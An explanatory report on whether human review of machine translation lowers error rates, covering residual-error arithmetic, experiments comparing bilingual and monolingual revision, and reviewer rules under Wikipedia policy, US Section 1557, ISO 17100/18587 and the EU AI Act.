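# Human review of machine-assisted work: who is qualified to check it, and does checking lower error rates?

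## What is human review of machine output, and what would it mean for it to work?

In human-in-the-loop review, a machine produces a draft and a person checks it, with the power to change or reject it, before anyone uses it. Translation agencies sell work done this way, and government agencies that use face-matching software often have a person confirm the matches. The person's job is to remove errors. How well this works depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the person finds, and how often the person makes a correct result wrong.

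When a child leaves the hospital, a doctor writes a short discharge note in English about what happened, which medicines to give and when to come back. The family may read only Somali. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o translate twenty such notes from a children's hospital, about 75 words long on average, into Somali and five other languages. A professional linguist then compared each draft with the English and corrected it where the meaning differed.

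### Terms

Translators call this job post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation by hand. Standard 18587 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017) defines two levels. Full post-editing aims for a text comparable to a human translator's. Light post-editing aims only for a text that readers can understand, which is a low bar for a note about medicines. According to the standard, a post-editor works with three texts: the source text (the original), the machine's draft, and the target text (the final translation).

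*Measuring post-editing time and effort for different types of machine translation errors* (Zaretskaya, Vela and colleagues, 2016) quotes an earlier definition by Koby, in which a person compares the source text with the machine translation and changes the translation until it suits its purpose. Someone who polishes a Somali translation without looking at the English source is doing monolingual review, which involves reading only the target text. Bilingual review involves comparing the two texts and requires dual proficiency, meaning enough skill in both languages to judge whether the translation keeps the meaning.

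Revision is the same kind of check, applied to a translation that another person made. ISO defines it as a "bilingual examination" of the target text against the source text. Its general standard for translation services (ISO, 2015) lists revision as a separate step from the translator's own check, so two people have checked a revised translation.

The errors fall into two broad kinds, accuracy and fluency. An accuracy error changes, adds or omits meaning. In an invented example, the doctor's "one tablet twice a day" is translated into faultless Somali as "one tablet every two days". A draft with the right dose but a wrong verb ending has a fluency error, which a reader of Somali can see without the English. This division is standard, though the labels vary, and Brewster and colleagues rate "adequacy" where others rate accuracy. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used error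 list, has a version on the website of the web-standards body W3C, and the simplest form of that version has only these two categories.

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of errors in the draft that they find and correctly fix. Their false-correction rate is the share of correct passages that they make wrong. Many changes are neither, because editors also replace good wording with other good wording. Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, therefore judge both whether a change is correct and whether it is necessary. A correct but unnecessary change takes time and doesn't affect the error rate.

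Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, used three commercial systems to translate English abstracts about language-processing software into French. Four people from the translation field and sixteen language-processing researchers then corrected the output. On the texts that both groups edited, the translators correctly fixed 194 of 358 machine errors, a catch rate of 54%, and introduced 26 new errors. The researchers fixed 255 of 353, or 72%, and introduced 33. The gap between the groups is hard to interpret because Minder and colleagues encouraged the researchers to edit their own papers, whose meaning they already knew.

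In the same counts, the translators left 131 errors untouched and changed another 33 without correcting them. They fixed 85% of the 227 errors they changed, and the researchers fixed 89% of theirs. Most of the uncorrected errors were ones that nobody had changed. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in an automated checker that looks up chemical facts in databases. It flagged 19% to 94% of errors, depending on the kind of fact, and 80% to 97% of repairs to flagged errors worked. This checker supplies the right answer with each flag, which a translator doesn't have. Even so, a study that reports only how many errors reviewers noticed gives an upper limit on the catch rate, because reviewers may not correctly fix every error they notice.

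### Four conditions and two meanings of "helps"

A fair test has to keep four kinds of output apart:

- manual work
- manual work that a second person has checked
- raw machine output
- machine output after review

"Review helps" can mean that reviewed output has fewer errors than raw output, which justifies having the reviewer, or that it has fewer errors than manual work, which justifies using the machine. People easily confuse these claims, and a study can support one while leaving the other open. Minder and colleagues find a clear improvement from raw to reviewed output, but nobody in their experiment translated an abstract from scratch, so it can't show whether machine translation with review produces fewer errors than manual translation. Brewster and colleagues included professional translation and used it as the comparison in their significance tests. They did not test edited output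 against raw output, and they describe no second-person check of the professional translations.

That last condition is the easiest to leave out. Without it, a machine's draft that a person has checked is compared with a person's draft that no one else has seen. If the checked draft does better, that may show only that checking is useful, whoever or whatever wrote the draft.

The number of corrections a reviewer makes is a poor measure of whether review works, because the errors that do the damage are the ones nobody corrected. In *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) proposes that an independent auditor check finished work from both workflows, with and without the machine, not knowing which is which. The same audit would work for all four conditions.

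### The residual error rate

The arithmetic is short. Let e be the share of items in the draft that are wrong, d the catch rate and f the false-correction rate. The reviewer leaves a share 1 − d of the wrong items as they were, and spoils a share f of the right ones. The share still wrong after review, the residual error rate R, is

R = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

In a hypothetical example, a machine and a human translator each translate the same 1,000 sentences. The machine gets 10% wrong and the human gets 5% wrong. One reviewer checks both translations, catching half of all errors but introducing errors into 1% of the correct sentences.

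| Workflow | Wrong in draft | Fixed | Newly spoiled | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 50 | – | – | 50 |
| Manual, with a second person's check | 50 | 25 | 9.5 | about 35 |
| Raw machine | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| Machine, with review | 100 | 50 | 9 | 59 |

Review helps in the first sense, because it cuts the machine's errors from 100 to 59. It fails in the second, because the unreviewed translator leaves only 50. The reviewer of the machine's draft would need to catch more than 59% of its errors to get below 50, and nearly 75% to get below the checked manual work. The 54% that Minder and colleagues' translators caught would not have been enough here, though that study counted errors rather than sentences, and the 10% and 5% error rates in this example are made up.

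If the same reviewer checks a 1,000-sentence draft from a better machine, one that gets 1% of sentences wrong, the draft starts with 10 bad sentences. The reviewer fixes 5 of them but spoils 1% of the 990 good ones, so the reviewed text has about 15 bad sentences and is worse than the original draft.

It helps, in the sense of beating the raw machine, only if

d·e > (1 − e)f

that is, only if the errors it removes outnumber the errors it adds. Solved for e, the condition is e > f/(d + f), which for this reviewer comes to about 2%. Below that the reviewer does net harm, and more diligence in hunting errors barely changes the picture. A reviewer who caught all 10 would still add 9.9. What would change it is restraint: with the catch rate still at half and the false-correction rate down to 0.1%, about 6 sentences would stay wrong.

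An organisation could easily miss this. It used to get 50 or 35 bad sentences from people and now gets 15, so a before-and-after comparison with manual work would make human review look like a great success, even though the machine made all of the improvement and the reviewer reversed some of it.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for language models that revise answers, and expresses it in terms of odds. The catch rate must exceed the false-correction rate multiplied by the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. That ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. So at 95% accuracy, a reviewer who spoils more than one in 19 correct items does harm even if they catch every error. Reitich applies this condition to an older result by Huang and colleagues, in which the model GPT-4 got 191 of 200 school mathematics problems right, but only 183 after reviewing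 its own answers. The score fell by eight, so the model must have spoiled at least eight correct answers. The reviewer in that test was an early model, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers.

### What the formula leaves out

R counts every wrong sentence equally, but in a hospital some errors are plainly more harmful than others. Minder and colleagues use a common scale that gives a neutral blemish 0 points, a minor error 1, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. In the earlier example of the machine with 10 bad sentences, if the 5 that the reviewer fixed were wrong doses, at 25 points each, and the 10 new errors were misplaced commas, at 1 point each, the reviewer removed 125 points and added 10. Review then greatly improved the weighted score even though it increased the number of errors. The weights are a convention, and nobody has established that a wrong dose is as bad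 as 25 misplaced commas, but any sensible weights would show that review helped here. Weighting could also show that review did harm when the count had improved, if a reviewer corrected several commas but introduced a wrong dose.

The other omission is harder to fix. The formula treats d and f as fixed traits of the reviewer, but evidence from other tasks suggests that both change with e. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in searches of simulated baggage quadrupled when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reviews research that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too. In these jobs, targets can appear in well under 1% of cases, according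 to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Reading a translation differs from searching an X-ray, so the effect may differ in size.

The false-alarm rate also falls when errors are rarer. In an experiment on people who label data, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports fewer misses and more false alarms as the true cases became more common. A reviewer of a very good draft would therefore probably find a smaller share of its errors but also leave more of its correct sentences alone. Fewer false alarms would not necessarily mean that review improves the draft in the 1% example, because the break-even point depends only on the ratio of f to d. If both halve, it stays at 2%, and the reviewer still turns 10 bad sentences into about 12.

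Better machines may also leave errors that are harder for people to catch. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces that commercial software had scored as similar. Some pairs were strangers whom the software would wrongly match at a loose security setting, where it confuses between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Others were strangers whom it would match even at a strict setting, where it confuses between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Reviewers missed 8.5% of the first kind of false match and 21% of the second, because the strangers in the second kind look more alike. Rarity cannot explain the difference, since every reviewer saw the same mix of pairs. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) cannot explain it either, since nobody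 told the reviewers what the software had decided.

The same reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches. With a false-correction rate of 33% in the formula, review would reduce the total number of mistakes only if more than a quarter of the software's matches were false. This overstates the problem for ordinary use. Edakoth and colleagues chose hard pairs, both matching and non-matching, and counted "not sure" as a rejection. They also showed three pairs of strangers for every true match, which may have pushed people towards answering "different". An agency might also accept wrongly rejecting several travellers to stop one impostor, which is the severity problem again.

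Reviewers may also have good reasons to put in less effort. Lijo models a worker who knows the machine's true error rate and keeps checking only while it is expected to save more time than it takes. Suppose an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up if it gets out. In the model, this worker lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts whether the machine errs in 10% of them or in 2%. The catch rate, d, therefore drops from about 92% to about 58% as the machine improves, and the work gets faster but no more accurate. If the worker believes that the machine is better than it is, more errors get through. The model assumes that the worker is rational and never makes a false correction, and Lijo tested it with an AI reviewer. It therefore gives a reason to expect d to fall, but doesn't show how far it falls in people.

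The worked example also assumed that a reviewer catches the same share of errors in human and machine drafts, which is doubtful. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) reports that human editors changed human translations less than machine translations, and suggests that familiar patterns may hide errors that would stand out in a machine's less familiar prose. The human drafts may also have needed fewer changes. If familiar patterns do hide errors, the second person's check of manual work catches less than half, and the figure of 35 is too low. At a catch rate of 30%, the checked manual work would keep about 45 bad sentences, and a reviewer of the machine's draft could leave fewer by catching 65%.

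## Which rules require a reviewer who knows both languages?

Someone who reads only Somali cannot tell when a translated discharge note gives a different dose from the one the doctor ordered. English Wikipedia, the US health department and the translation industry's standards bodies all require a reviewer with some skill in both languages. They differ on how reviewers must prove that skill and whether reviewers must compare the two texts.

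### English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia prohibits its volunteer editors from using large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to write or rewrite articles, with two exceptions. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the policy, which lets editors use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own prose and to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia.

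Editors who translate with a language model must follow Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline. It requires them to know both languages well enough to confirm that the translation is accurate. They must remove anything the model made up and any other breach of the site's core content policies. They must also check that the translation fairly reflects the original article's sources, and follow the usual translation procedures, including attribution. The guideline applies to any online translation tool unless the editor has confirmed that the tool contains no language model.

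Checking the sources requires more than comparing the translation with the original. If a Portuguese article misreports a book, a perfect English translation repeats the mistake. A reviewer who compares only the two articles will find nothing wrong, but the text still fails the guideline. If the book is in German, the editor may need to know German as well as Portuguese and English.

An editor may keep raw output in their personal pages or in draft space, but must immediately tag it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. The tag adds the page to a public list so that another volunteer can check it, though the editor who ran the model can also be the reviewer.

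The guideline also does not include a language test. Editors judge their own skill, and someone who overrates their Spanish may believe they comply. Some groups add their own checks. For example, senior editors at one paid translation project review samples of the work, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*.

Wikipedia's older page on its content translation tool explains why the site disabled machine translation in that tool, and gives a missed negation as an example of the damage. Under the page's rules, anyone who cleans up such output must be fluent in English but need only understand the source language well enough to be sure that the meaning has survived. This suits the task, since a post-editor reads one language and writes the other. Other editions of Wikipedia make their own rules, and Spanish Wikipedia bans language models with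 no exception for translation, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles*.

### The US health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform of 2010, prohibits discrimination, including on the basis of national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. Regulators treat language as part of national origin. The regulations that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under this section in 2024 cover nearly the whole health system, from hospitals and clinics to insurers and state agencies (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025, *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557*).

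The clause on machine translation is 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

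Meeting any one of the three conditions is enough. A discharge note that lists doses clearly meets the second and probably all three, while a notice about new parking hours probably meets none.

In a December 2024 letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557*, HHS explained how it reads the clause. Where the rule doesn't require review, patients should get a warning that the translation may contain errors. In an emergency, an ambulance crew may use machine translation first and have a qualified translator check it as soon as practicable. By then the patient may already have acted on a wrong translation, so the check can only lead to a correction afterward.

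The letter is not binding, and its wording is imprecise in one place. It joins the conditions for skipping review with "or", so a literal reader might think a text needs no review if even one of the three triggers is missing. Under the regulation, a text can skip review only if all three are missing.

It is also unclear whether the clause covers speech. In the letter, HHS describes machine translation as text-based, but Youdelman and de Kervor think the clause does cover speech. If they are right, it would be hard to use a phone app to interpret a consultation about treatment, because nobody can review a spoken sentence before the patient hears it.

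A separate section, 92.4, defines a qualified translator as someone who, in the wording HHS quotes, has "demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding" both English and another written language. Translators must be able to translate effectively, accurately and impartially, without changes, omissions or additions, and must follow accepted ethical principles such as confidentiality. HHS adds that people can't show they qualify just by describing themselves as proficient. A hospital therefore can't give the Somali draft to a nurse just because she says she speaks Somali, whereas Wikipedia relies on such self-assessment.

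The definition doesn't specify an exam, a certificate or a minimum score, so hospitals have to decide what counts as a demonstration. One hospital may well accept evidence that another would reject.

Section 92.201 also leaves the method of review open. It requires a reviewer who could compare the draft with the English, but it doesn't require the comparison. A qualified translator who read only the Somali draft would arguably have "reviewed" it, though this interpretation is hard to defend because HHS writes that the purpose of the review is to ensure accuracy.

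### Is the health rule still in force?

The clause was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026. A federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*. The Federal Register notice (2026) lists the removed parts, which all concern gender identity. The list does not include 92.201 or the definitions in 92.4, and the other provisions remain in force. When HHS announced the change on 1 June 2026, it promised to keep enforcing the protections against national-origin discrimination.

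Several other changes in related federal policy did not alter the rule. An executive order of March 2025 made English the official language of the United States, but according to Youdelman and de Kervor, it applies only to federal agencies and does not change hospitals' duties. In January 2026, HHS withdrew a batch of older civil rights documents in *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192*, but did not withdraw the language-access letter.

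In a more substantial change in July 2026, HHS stopped treating unintentional discrimination as a violation of Title VI, a 1964 civil rights law that had also supported language access. Previously, a hospital could violate HHS's Title VI regulations if its practices had the effect of excluding Somali speakers, but a violation now requires intent to discriminate. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change is limited to Title VI. The machine-translation clause is in Section 1557 and doesn't mention intent, so it probably matters more now.

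HHS also plans to propose new Section 1557 regulations, which the government listed in its regulatory agenda in July 2026 without publishing a text. The Center for Reproductive Rights, a campaign group, predicts in *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) that the proposal will deal with sex discrimination, which would leave the translation clause unchanged.

Officials decide enforcement case by case, with no set error count to apply. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they give substantial weight to the importance of the communication and also consider how effective the organisation's written language procedures are.

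### The translation industry's standards

Industry standards are voluntary, but an agency must follow them if it wants a certificate or if its contract with a client requires it. The first Europe-wide standard for translation services, EN 15038, appeared in 2006. It required a second person, competent in both languages, to revise every translation.

EN 15038 was less clear about what the reviser had to do. Its definition of revision included comparing the source and target texts, but its clause on the reviser's duties called for comparison only as the project required. An agency could read the standard as always requiring comparison, or as letting the reviser read only the target text if the client hadn't asked for a comparison. Like the US health rule, the standard required someone able to check the translation against the source but did not clearly require that check.

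ISO 17100, which replaced EN 15038 in 2015, made it compulsory for the reviser to compare the translation with the source text. Translators must prove their competence with a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time professional experience, or five years of such experience without a degree. Revisers need the same, plus experience of translating or revising in the subject area. These qualifications are much easier to verify than the "demonstrated proficiency" the health rule requires, although a diploma is weak evidence of how many errors its holder will notice.

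ISO 17100 excludes machine translation followed by post-editing, which falls under ISO 18587. Post-editors need qualifications similar to those of translators, and experience of post-editing counts towards them. They must be competent in both languages and have some knowledge of how translation software works and where it tends to go wrong.

ISO 18587 does not require the agency to have a second person revise the post-editor's work. Under the two standards, at least two qualified people work on a human translation, but a machine translation may have only one. If quality falls when an agency switches to machine drafts, the loss of the independent check may be part of the reason.

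### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most general rule on human review. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

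For most high-risk systems, the requirement that overseers have "competence, training and authority" is in Article 26, which applies to the organisations that use the systems. People often cite Article 14 instead, but it uses these words only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

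The face-matching experiment by Edakoth and colleagues allows a rough estimate of the effect of a second confirmation. If two of its reviewers judged independently and both had to confirm a match, they would accept about 4% of the most deceptive false matches instead of 21%, but only about 45% of the true matches instead of 67%. The second reviewer mostly replaces wrongly accepted matches with wrongly rejected ones. Real pairs of reviewers would gain less, because the same lookalikes tend to fool everybody.

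Translation will seldom fall under these articles. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, policing and asylum decisions, and the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that need not count as high-risk. Neither article mentions languages, though an asylum office that did have to comply might reasonably conclude that "competence" to oversee a translation includes being able to read both texts.

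Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 2 August 2026 to uses on the high-risk list and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The original dates may no longer hold, so anyone relying on Article 14 may want to check the amended text.

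### Does any rule set an error rate?

| Rule | Who reviews | Proof of skill in both languages | Must they compare the texts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | The editor or another volunteer | Own judgement | Implied |
| US health rule | A qualified translator | "Demonstrated", with no set test | Not stated |
| EN 15038 (replaced) | A second person | Degree or experience | Unclear |
| ISO 17100 | A second person | Degree or experience | Yes |
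| ISO 18587 | The post-editor | Degree or experience | Yes, as part of post-editing |
| EU AI Act | A competent, trained person with authority | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these rules sets the share of errors a reviewer must catch or the error rate allowed in the finished text. The health rule comes closest because it requires language services to be "accurate", but it sets no numerical standard. The phrase "without changes, omissions, or additions" describes what a qualified translator is able to do, and a hospital can't assume that every document meets that standard. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but that figure describes the machine's output before review. The ISO standards leave quality to the agreement between agency and client, who can write an error limit into the contract.

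A hospital satisfies the review clause whether its translator catches nine errors in ten or one in ten. In the second case, the hospital may be breaking its separate duty to be accurate, but probably no one will know until a patient complains.

One practical reason to write rules this way is that an inspector can check a diploma before any harm occurs. To measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, someone has to plant errors in drafts or pay a second expert to look for what the first one missed, and repeat this for each language. A small clinic with one Somali translator could hardly manage that.

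The case for these rules depends on qualified people catching more errors, and the experiment by Minder and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they do. The language-processing researchers, few of whom would presumably qualify as post-editors under ISO 18587, fixed a larger share of the machine's errors than the translators did. This suggests that knowledge of the subject can matter as much as the qualifications these rules check, though it doesn't show that translation credentials are worthless, since the researchers could edit their own papers. ISO 17100 requires revisers to have experience in the subject area, while the health rule requires only that a translator can handle "any necessary specialized vocabulary".

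## Why does a reviewer need both languages?

Suppose a doctor ends a discharge note with "Do not stop the antibiotic when the fever goes," and the machine drops the "not" when translating the note into Somali for the patient's parents. The Somali sentence is grammatical, fits the rest of the note, and sounds like sensible advice to most readers. A reviewer who reads only Somali has no obvious reason to question it, and one who reads only English sees a correct sentence. A reviewer can find the error only by comparing the two sentences, which requires understanding both languages.

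Someone who reads only the translation can catch fluency errors and some accuracy errors, such as words left in English, a sentence that contradicts the one before, or nonsense. If the draft told the parents to stop the fever when the antibiotic goes, anyone would suspect a mistake, but not everyone could work out what the doctor had written.

A reviewer who reads only the source language can do less, and mostly before the machine translates the text. A nurse who reads only English can see that a note gives no dose or uses an abbreviation that software may mistranslate. In the Somali translation, she might also notice a missing paragraph or a 5 that has become a 50, but she couldn't tell whether any sentence has the right meaning.

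The errors that both readers miss are fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, give an example from eBay's help pages. In the English text, people can usually buy cheaper items without an account, but need one to bid in an auction. The machine left out the sentence about auctions, and nothing in the remaining Portuguese showed that it was missing. In a travel review, a "steep" mountain ridge became an "incredible" one.

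Editors can also introduce fluent but wrong sentences themselves. In an experiment reported in *Monolingual post-editing* (Nitzke 2016), an English text said that Sudan's government included a minister whom the International Criminal Court had charged with crimes against humanity. An editor who saw only the machine's German translation wrote a smooth sentence saying that the government had been invited to a ministerial meeting about such crimes. After an edit like that, the next reader of the German is even less likely to notice the error.

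### What comparing the texts adds

Robert (2014), in *La relecture unilingue*, measured how much difference it makes to compare a translation with the original. She recruited 16 professional revisers in Belgium, all native French speakers used to revising translations from Dutch. Each revised four press releases of about 500 words, which translation students had put into French. The errors were the students' own, and a panel of nine specialists had agreed on them. Each reviser used a different procedure for each text: reading the translation alone, comparing it with the Dutch, comparing and then rereading the translation, or reading the translation and then comparing.

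| Procedure | Accuracy errors fixed | Other errors fixed | All errors fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation alone | 18% | 37% | 26% | 21 min |
| Comparison | 46% | 41% | 43% | 27 min |
| Comparison, then translation alone | 54% | 44% | 49% | 34 min |
| Translation alone, then comparison | 42% | 48% | 44% | 32 min |

The "other" errors concern language and style, or how well the text suits its readers. For accuracy errors, the gap between reading alone and comparing (18% against 46%) was statistically significant (p = 0.02), meaning a gap this large would turn up about one time in fifty if the two procedures were equally good. Over all error types, the gap was 26% against 43% (p = 0.07), just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With only 16 revisers, that result is poor evidence that the procedures are equally good, and Robert still advises comparing.

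Revisers fixed 37% of the other errors when reading the French alone and 41% when comparing it with the Dutch, a difference well within chance. She had expected them to spot unnatural French better when reading alone, without the Dutch to distract them. Reading alone saved about six minutes, but that could easily be chance too (p = 0.49).

Robert also logged the revisers' keystrokes and asked them to think aloud, so she could count errors that they noticed but didn't fix. When they read only the translation, they noticed 31% of the accuracy errors and correctly fixed 18%. When they compared it with the source, they noticed 59% and fixed 46%. They fixed a little under three-fifths of the errors they noticed without the source, and nearly four-fifths with it. This makes sense because a reviser who suspects a sentence is wrong still has to find out what it should say, and the answer is in the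 source.

All of these revisers knew Dutch, however, and when "reading alone" they could look at the Dutch whenever they were in doubt. The experiment therefore tests the effect of comparing the texts, but not the effect of knowing Dutch. Some of the 18% presumably came from those glances at the source, so a reviewer without Dutch might well have scored lower. The drafts were also translated by students, whose mistakes may be harder or easier to see than a machine's. Robert also cautions that her statistical analysis doesn't separate the effect of the procedure from the effects of the particular reviser and text.

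### Can reading the translation alone do harm?

Nine years earlier, Brunette, Gagnon and Hine (2005) had reached a harsher conclusion. According to Mossop's *Empirical studies of revision* (2007), their experiment had 14 professional translators revise 23 translations between English and French. The translators first compared each translation with its source, then revised it again a few days later by reading only the target text.

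Mossop gives counts for the translators who worked from English into French. When they read only the translation, they fixed 81 errors, left 890 and introduced 89, so the texts ended up with slightly more errors than before. When they compared the translation with the source, they left 727 errors and introduced 113. If both rounds started with the same errors, comparing fixed about 244, which is about twice as many as it added and raises the catch rate from 8% to 25%. Brunette and colleagues called monolingual revision "an irrational practice, even less helpful than no revision". It hurt the quality of the French as well as its accuracy.

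The order of the rounds should have favoured reading the translation alone, since the translators had seen the source only days before. But they weren't used to working without it, which Brunette and colleagues suggest may explain the poor result. The low catch rates in both rounds also suggest that the judges had a broad view of what needed correcting. Mossop warned in 2007 against drawing practical conclusions from a single study. Robert's later experiment, with different languages, people and texts, supports the same conclusion about accuracy, though reading alone seems to have done less badly there.

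### Does it matter which text comes first?

*Translation Revision* (Ipsen and Dam, 2016) seems at first to contradict this. Nine people who were about to finish a translation degree, or had just finished one, revised a Danish translation of a Spanish telephone advertisement with 45 errors in it. They had 40 minutes to work however they liked, and then explained in interviews what they had done. Ipsen and Dam counted every error that a reviser noticed, even if the correction was wrong.

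The five revisers who began with the Danish translation noticed between 49% and 80% of the errors, while the four who began with the Spanish source noticed between 38% and 47%. Of the eight errors of accuracy and completeness, the translation-first group noticed 65% on average and the source-first group 31%. The three best revisers read the Danish and looked at the Spanish only when in doubt, which Robert calls reading the translation alone. They then read the Danish again.

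Several things could explain why this worked so much better than it did in Belgium. These revisers went through the text twice. They also had the Spanish next to the Danish on the screen, so they could check it quickly, while Robert's revisers had the Dutch on paper. Most importantly, they chose their own method, and perhaps good revisers prefer to start with the translation. It is hard to say more from nine people, one of whom did far better than the rest. In any case, checking the Spanish when in doubt only helps a reviser who can read it.

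In a later experiment, *Source or Target First?*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues set the order themselves. They had 20 translation students correct a machine translation of an English news article into French or Italian. For half of the article, the software showed the English first and hid the translation behind a button, and for the other half it did the reverse. The students fixed about 50% of the machine's errors either way. So the order itself probably matters little, and the pattern that Ipsen and Dam found may have more to do with the revisers than with their method.

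The students did work differently when they saw the translation first. They spent an average of 58 seconds on each segment before opening the English, and some rewrote the whole segment before checking what it was supposed to say. They did no worse this way, which is slight evidence against the value of careful comparison, though they did still open the English at some stage. Their behaviour also means that a reviewer who knows both languages may work mostly from one, so requiring proficiency in both without requiring comparison doesn't ensure that reviewers compare the texts.

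One way to keep the source in a reviser's mind is to play it aloud. Ciobanu, Ragni and Secară (2019) tried this with a computer voice in *Speech Synthesis in the Translation Revision Process*. According to Volkart and colleagues, revisers who heard the source while they worked produced better revisions, most clearly in correcting accuracy errors. This fits the idea that people miss accuracy errors partly because they aren't attending to the source. But the benefit may not carry over to post-editing. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for analysing the effect of speech* describes an experiment in which 21 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into German. Listening improved quality only slightly and slowed the work substantially.

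### Taking the source away

A reviewer who can't read the source is in a worse position than one who chooses not to look at it. Nitzke came closer to testing the first case by withholding the source. Twelve professional translators and twelve translation students each corrected four machine translations from English into German, two with the English text and two without it. The texts were 100 to 148 words long.

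Without the English source, the editors left an average of 2.23 content errors per text, about seven times the average of 0.30 with it. Fluency errors, such as those in spelling and grammar, hardly differed (1.30 without the source, 1.56 with it).

Nitzke found no correlation between how long people had studied or worked as translators and how many errors they left when editing without the source. She attributes this to the task, since they could only guess at the original. They all knew English, though, and when puzzled they sometimes translated a German word back into English to work out what the machine had misread, which someone with no English couldn't have done.

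Older machine output gives a similar picture. Krings (2001), whose study Mossop reviews, had German-speaking students of technical translation correct machine output without seeing the source. They fixed almost 80% of the errors, and judges raised their rating of the text from 2.39 to 3.38 out of 5, but most of the remaining errors were the kind that would seriously mislead a reader. When the machine had mistaken a noun for a verb, for example, the students guessed the meaning from context and general knowledge. They got about half of such cases right, and in the others often produced something very different from the original.

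Having the source text does not always give a reviewer a clear advantage. Germann, Mitchell and Roguet (2014), in *Data and report from user studies on monolingual post-editing*, asked 13 volunteers to correct machine translations of posts from a computer-security forum. Judges scored the results from 1 to 4. For translations into French, all three editors with the source (3.51 to 3.73) scored higher than all three without it (3.13 to 3.19), who barely improved on the raw output (3.09). For translations into English, the two groups' scores overlapped. The best editor without the source scored 3.52 and the best with it scored 3.60, but two of the other three editors without it scored slightly below the raw output.

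In a separate comparison on texts about medical relief and baby massage, Germann and colleagues found that judges preferred the version edited without the source text in 45 cases and the version edited with it in 29, and saw no difference in 31. The editors without the source had started from a better machine translation, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A good enough draft may well help an editor more than knowing a second language, but this comparison can't separate the two effects.

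### Reviewers who could not read the source

Only a few researchers have tested people who really didn't know the source language, and the main experiments are more than ten years old. Machine translation has improved so much since then that the scores are out of date, but the kinds of error people missed are still instructive.

Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, gave ten students at the University of Edinburgh eight short news stories, four in Arabic and four in Chinese. None of the students could read either script. They corrected a machine translation of each story, and for half of the stories the software also offered alternative translations of each phrase. Judges compared every sentence with a professional translation and accepted it only if it was fluent and had the same meaning.

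The students got 35% of the Arabic sentences right and 28% of the Chinese. Other professional translations scored 61% and 66% by the same standard, so it was evidently strict. The three best students scored 48% to 50% on Arabic, about the same as the weakest professional. Results also varied by subject. The students came close to the professionals on a story about Iraqi politics, but those who had only the draft got 12% of the sentences right in a Chinese story about an American goalkeeper.

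Koehn takes this variation as a sign that knowledge of the subject matters, although the machine's drafts were also better for some stories than for others. In the football story, the machine muddled a sentence saying that the next match, against Colombia, would probably be the last of the tournament for both the goalkeeper and the American team. One student worked this out, but another wrote that Colombia and the United States were likely to end up in the final. Both versions are good English, but a reader who knew how the tournament stood would have had a better chance of picking the correct one.

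Names were harder, because the students had no way to recover the correct name when Johndroe came out of the Chinese as "Strong Zhuo" or "Qiang Zhuo". Numbers also caused trouble, and not only for the students. One of the professionals turned 243 millimetres of rain into 243 centimetres. Someone who knew no Chinese could have caught that error, because nearly two and a half metres of rain in two days is implausible.

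Schwartz tested the idea about subject knowledge directly in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage* (2014). An English speaker who was an expert in the subject but knew no French corrected a machine translation of a French scientific article. The expert saw the output of three translation systems for each of the article's 241 segments, most of them sentences, and marked each corrected segment as confident or as needing some help from a bilingual colleague.

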